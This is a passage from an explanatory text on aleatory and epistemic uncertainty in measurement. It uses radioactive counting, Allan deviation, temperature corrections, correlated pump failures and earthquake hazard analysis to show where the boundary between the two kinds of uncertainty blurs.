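Another common case is 1/f noise, or flicker noise, which affects many electronic components and clocks. Its power is inversely proportional to frequency, so slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. Averaging over a longer time removes more of the fast fluctuations, but it also gives slower, stronger ones time to develop. The two effects offset each other, so longer averages are no more stable than short ones.

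David Allan, of the US National Bureau of Standards, dealt with this problem in the 1960s while studying atomic clocks. With 1/f noise, the ordinary standard deviation keeps growing as the record gets longer, so it does not settle on any single figure. Allan's method divides the record into consecutive blocks of length τ, averages the readings in each block, and compares each average ȳ with the next:

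Allan deviation = √(½ × average of (ȳₖ₊₁ − ȳₖ)²)

The factor of ½ makes the Allan deviation equal the ordinary standard deviation of a block average when the readings are independent. In that case, it halves each time the block length quadruples. With 1/f noise it is the same for every block length, and with a steady drift it grows in proportion to the length.

Suppose the detector's results drift upwards by 1%, or 4 Bq, per day while the laboratory counts its sample continuously:

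| Block length | Contribution of counting | Contribution of drift | Allan deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 4.00 Bq | 0.003 Bq | 4.00 Bq |
| 30 minutes | 0.94 Bq | 0.06 Bq | 0.94 Bq |
| 2.5 hours | 0.42 Bq | 0.29 Bq | 0.51 Bq |
| 8 hours | 0.24 Bq | 0.94 Bq | 0.97 Bq |
| 24 hours | 0.14 Bq | 2.83 Bq | 2.83 Bq |

The Allan deviation reaches its minimum at about two and a half hours. After that, the drift outweighs the gain from extra counts, so a laboratory that wants a more stable result should recalibrate and start again rather than keep counting. If the detector had 1/f noise instead of a drift, the Allan deviation would fall at first and then level off.

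The Allan deviation depends only on differences between averages, so a constant offset cancels, as it does in every measure of scatter. If the detector's efficiency is 2% too high throughout, the last column hardly changes. The method can be used to find how long averaging keeps making results more repeatable, but not how far they are from the true activity.

### Scatter from causes that nobody tracks

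Drift is easy to recognise in a long record, but other causes can look like pure chance. Suppose the detector's efficiency rises by 0.5% for every degree of room temperature, which adds 2 Bq to the measured activity. If the temperature varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 °C, it causes a scatter of 4 Bq, which combines with the 4 Bq from counting to give 5.7 Bq in all. The variance of the counts is then about twice their mean. A laboratory without a thermometer could reasonably include the extra scatter in its model as random noise.

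With a thermometer, the staff can plot 100 results against temperature and fit a straight line. Its slope is 2 Bq per degree, with an uncertainty of about 0.2 Bq per degree. After correction, the results scatter by 4 Bq again, and the uncertainty in the slope adds only about 0.4 Bq to a run taken 2 °C from the average temperature. Although the physics of the detector has not changed, most of what looked like chance has become a correction, and a small part has become epistemic uncertainty about the slope.

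*Transfer of aleatory to epistemic uncertainty within earthquake ground motion prediction* (Douglas, 2017) illustrates how variability becomes epistemic uncertainty as prediction methods grow more sophisticated. A simple formula might predict the shaking at a site from the earthquake's magnitude and distance. Part of the scatter around its predictions comes from differences in the ground from site to site. Adding a term for each site removes that part of the scatter, but the term is itself uncertain because engineers have to estimate it, often from few recorded earthquakes.

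### Whether the model decides

Cases like these have led many specialists to conclude that the distinction depends on the analyst's model and purpose. In a 1996 article about hazardous waste, the decision analyst Stephen Hora argued that the same quantity can have aleatory uncertainty in one study and epistemic uncertainty in another, depending on the study's purpose. For example, a manufacturer may want to know how many of next year's detectors will fall below an efficiency of 0.24. Efficiency varies randomly from one unit to the next, so the manufacturer treats the uncertainty as aleatory. For a laboratory that owns one of these detectors, the uncertainty is epistemic, because the efficiency is a single fixed number that the laboratory doesn't know exactly.

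The label can also change over time. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an ICLR Blogposts review of the debate in machine learning, recounts an argument for this from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, following the engineer Michael Faber. The strength of the concrete in a planned building will vary with the mix and the weather, and nobody can test it yet, so an engineer treats the uncertainty as aleatory. Once the builders have poured the concrete, its strength is a fact that the engineer can investigate by drilling out samples, and the uncertainty has become epistemic. On this view, modellers choose the label to communicate which uncertainties to try to reduce.

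Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, makes the stronger claim that the boundary is a decision about where to stop refining a model and "not a property of the world". This describes the thermometer example well, since the laboratory chose whether to record the temperature, but it is much harder to accept for radioactive decay. No thermometer or better model would let the laboratory predict the next count more closely than to within about 100, and the same limit applies under Bohm's theory.

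*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of irreducible uncertainty. The uncertainty in a die roll is irreducible only relative to a model that ignores the details of the throw, while the uncertainty in radioactive decay, under standard quantum mechanics, is irreducible because of a physical law. Both kinds enter the law of total variance in the same way, which is probably why people seldom separate them.

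Even when a physical law sets the chance of decay, whether the uncertainty about a particular count is aleatoric or epistemic also depends on when someone asks and what they can find out. Suppose the detector runs overnight and a computer saves the count. The evening before, the uncertainty of ± 100 is aleatoric. In the morning, before anyone reads the count, the staff's uncertainty is still ± 100, but it is now epistemic because they can remove it by opening the file.

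Even people who accept that decay is fundamentally random disagree about how to classify the 4 Bq. Physicists usually call it statistical, and many would also call it aleatoric. Haußmann and colleagues reserve "aleatoric" for the scatter of individual outcomes, which does not shrink with more data. They class the uncertainty of an estimated rate as epistemic because more data reduces it. They also call quantum randomness and intrinsic detector noise "systematic", because more data cannot reduce them. Few experimenters would recognise that use of the word, since the scatter of a Poisson count is the textbook example of a random error.

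### Why engineers keep the two apart

Many engineers insist on separating the two kinds of uncertainty, even though the boundary between them can move. Li and colleagues describe aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the observer, and recommend that engineers model them separately. Their example is a structure whose resistance averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, under a load that averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both are normally distributed, the load has a 0.27% chance of exceeding the resistance.

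The figure of 1 in 370 assumes that the engineer knows the two averages and the two standard deviations exactly. Li and colleagues then let each vary within a range, such as 45 to 55 for the average resistance and 9 to 11 for its standard deviation. The failure probability could then be as low as 1 in 19,000 or as high as 1 in 36. They take this wide range as a sign that the engineer needs more data, which the single figure would have hidden. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) argues that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty determines which methods are suitable and what their results can legitimately represent.

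The phrase "a property of the structure" describes a population of structures better than a single one. Steel beams vary in strength as they leave the mill, but each beam in a finished building has one strength, which an engineer could in principle test. The practical advice holds in either case, because the two kinds of uncertainty affect calculations differently.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen stress that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on each other. For example, suppose a plant has two backup pumps of the same design, and its engineers think there is a 10% chance that the design has a hidden flaw. With the flaw, a pump fails to start once in 10 attempts, and without it, once in 1,000. The overall probability that one pump fails is 1.09%. If the engineers treated this figure as pure chance, they would square it and get a 1 in 8,400 probability that both fail. But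 if one pump has the flaw, the other does too, so the correct probability is 0.1 × 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.001², or about 1 in 1,000. The mistake makes the backup system look eight times safer than it is. An analyst who treats the detector's efficiency error as independent from run to run makes the same mistake.

### Earthquake hazard

The argument has gone furthest in the study of earthquake hazard, where engineers need the probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. In the United States, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) recommended that analysts separate the two kinds of uncertainty throughout and show the epistemic part in full. It argued that this helps analysts communicate their results, keeps them disciplined and makes the results complete. A review panel assessed the recommendations in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*.

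The panel's main objection was that equally legitimate models divide the same total uncertainty differently. One model treats earthquakes in a region as a Poisson process with the same rate everywhere, so most of the uncertainty is aleatory. Another represents individual faults, whose number, positions and state of stress are mostly unknown, so much more of the uncertainty is epistemic. Both models give about the same average hazard, because the analysts know equally little in either case.

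The difference matters if a regulator relies on the median instead of the average. In a simplified example, analysts using the first model might put the rate of damaging earthquakes at a site at 1 in 1,000 per year. With the second, they might estimate a 10% chance that there is an active fault nearby, which would produce such an earthquake once in 100 years on average, and practically no danger otherwise. The average rate is 1 in 1,000 per year under both models, but the median is 1 in 1,000 under the first and practically zero under the second. A regulator that required a median below 1 in 10,000 would reject the site under the first model and approve it under the second, although the chance of a damaging earthquake next year is the same.

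The panel therefore considered the average a safer basis for decisions than the median. It compared the problem to a coin bet, where a rational person should accept the same odds before the toss, when the uncertainty is aleatory, and after it, when the coin has landed but is still covered.

The panel did see one case in which a decision should depend on more than the average, when the hazard estimate may change during the life of a building. If a survey finds that the fault is active, the estimated hazard rises tenfold, and the owner may have to strengthen the building at great cost. If the survey rules the fault out, the owner gains little, because the building is already standing. An owner who expects such a survey may sensibly pay for a stronger building now. The decision depends on how far the estimate may move, and ignorance that nobody will resolve does not move it.

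The panel also agreed that separating the two kinds is very useful while experts are comparing models and judging one another's evidence, but thought an elaborate separation was unnecessary for calculating the average hazard, as long as analysts included the total uncertainty. Displaying the separation can also mislead people. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* warns that they may misinterpret the resulting upper and lower bounds on probabilities.

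Machine-learning researchers, who borrowed the two terms to describe uncertain predictions, have run into the same ambiguity. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that the field uses the two terms for more than two quantities. In an example from ICLR Blogposts, a model has only two possibilities left, that an outcome is certain to happen or that it is certain not to. The model's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if it means how many remain.

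### Three criteria that usually agree

Much of the dispute over measurement comes from using one pair of words for three properties of an uncertainty: whether a physical law fixes its probability distribution, whether more information would reduce it, and whether the error stays the same when someone repeats the measurement. JCGM uses only repetition to define random error, while Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen use only the prospect of reduction to define aleatory uncertainty. The three criteria agree in simple cases. The scatter of the next decay count follows a law, no information reduces it, and it differs in each run. An error in the reference source's certificate follows no known law, a comparison with a better source would reduce the uncertainty, and the error is the same in every run. Other cases give mixed answers:

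| Source of uncertainty | Does a physical law fix its distribution? | Would more information reduce it? | Is the error the same in every repetition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter of the next count | Yes | No | No |
| Wrong certificate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chance fluctuation in a reused calibration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of decays in each new calibration | Yes | Yes, afterwards | No |
| Room temperature that nobody records | No | Yes | No |
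| Wrong certificate, with the equipment and source gone | No | No | Yes |

When several runs reuse the same calibration, the error in the efficiency is the same in every run. Its standard deviation is still better founded than that of most systematic effects, because the Poisson law gives the probability of every possible calibration count.

An uncertainty can also be reducible even when it comes from a physical law. The reference source has an expected output of exactly 10,000 decays, but the actual number varies by about 100 from one calibration to the next. This variation contributes 625 of the calibration count's variance of 2,500. The other 1,875 comes from chance in which decays the detector registers. Nobody can predict the actual number of decays, but a second counter that surrounded the source and caught every decay would measure it, and the laboratory could then remove the first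 part. The uncertainty in the efficiency would fall from 2% to 1.73%, and its contribution to the uncertainty in the activity from 8 to 6.9 Bq.

Whether an error varies between runs does not determine whether its uncertainty can be reduced. The effect of room temperature varies from run to run, yet a cheap thermometer lets the experimenter correct for most of it. Conversely, suppose a laboratory published a result long ago and has since scrapped its detector and discarded its reference source, and its sample has decayed away. If the source's certificate was wrong, the resulting error is the same in every run the laboratory recorded, and nobody can now measure it. Physicists would call the error systematic and the uncertainty epistemic, because it comes from ignorance of a fixed fact. By Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's test, the uncertainty is aleatory, because no modeller can see a way to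 reduce it.
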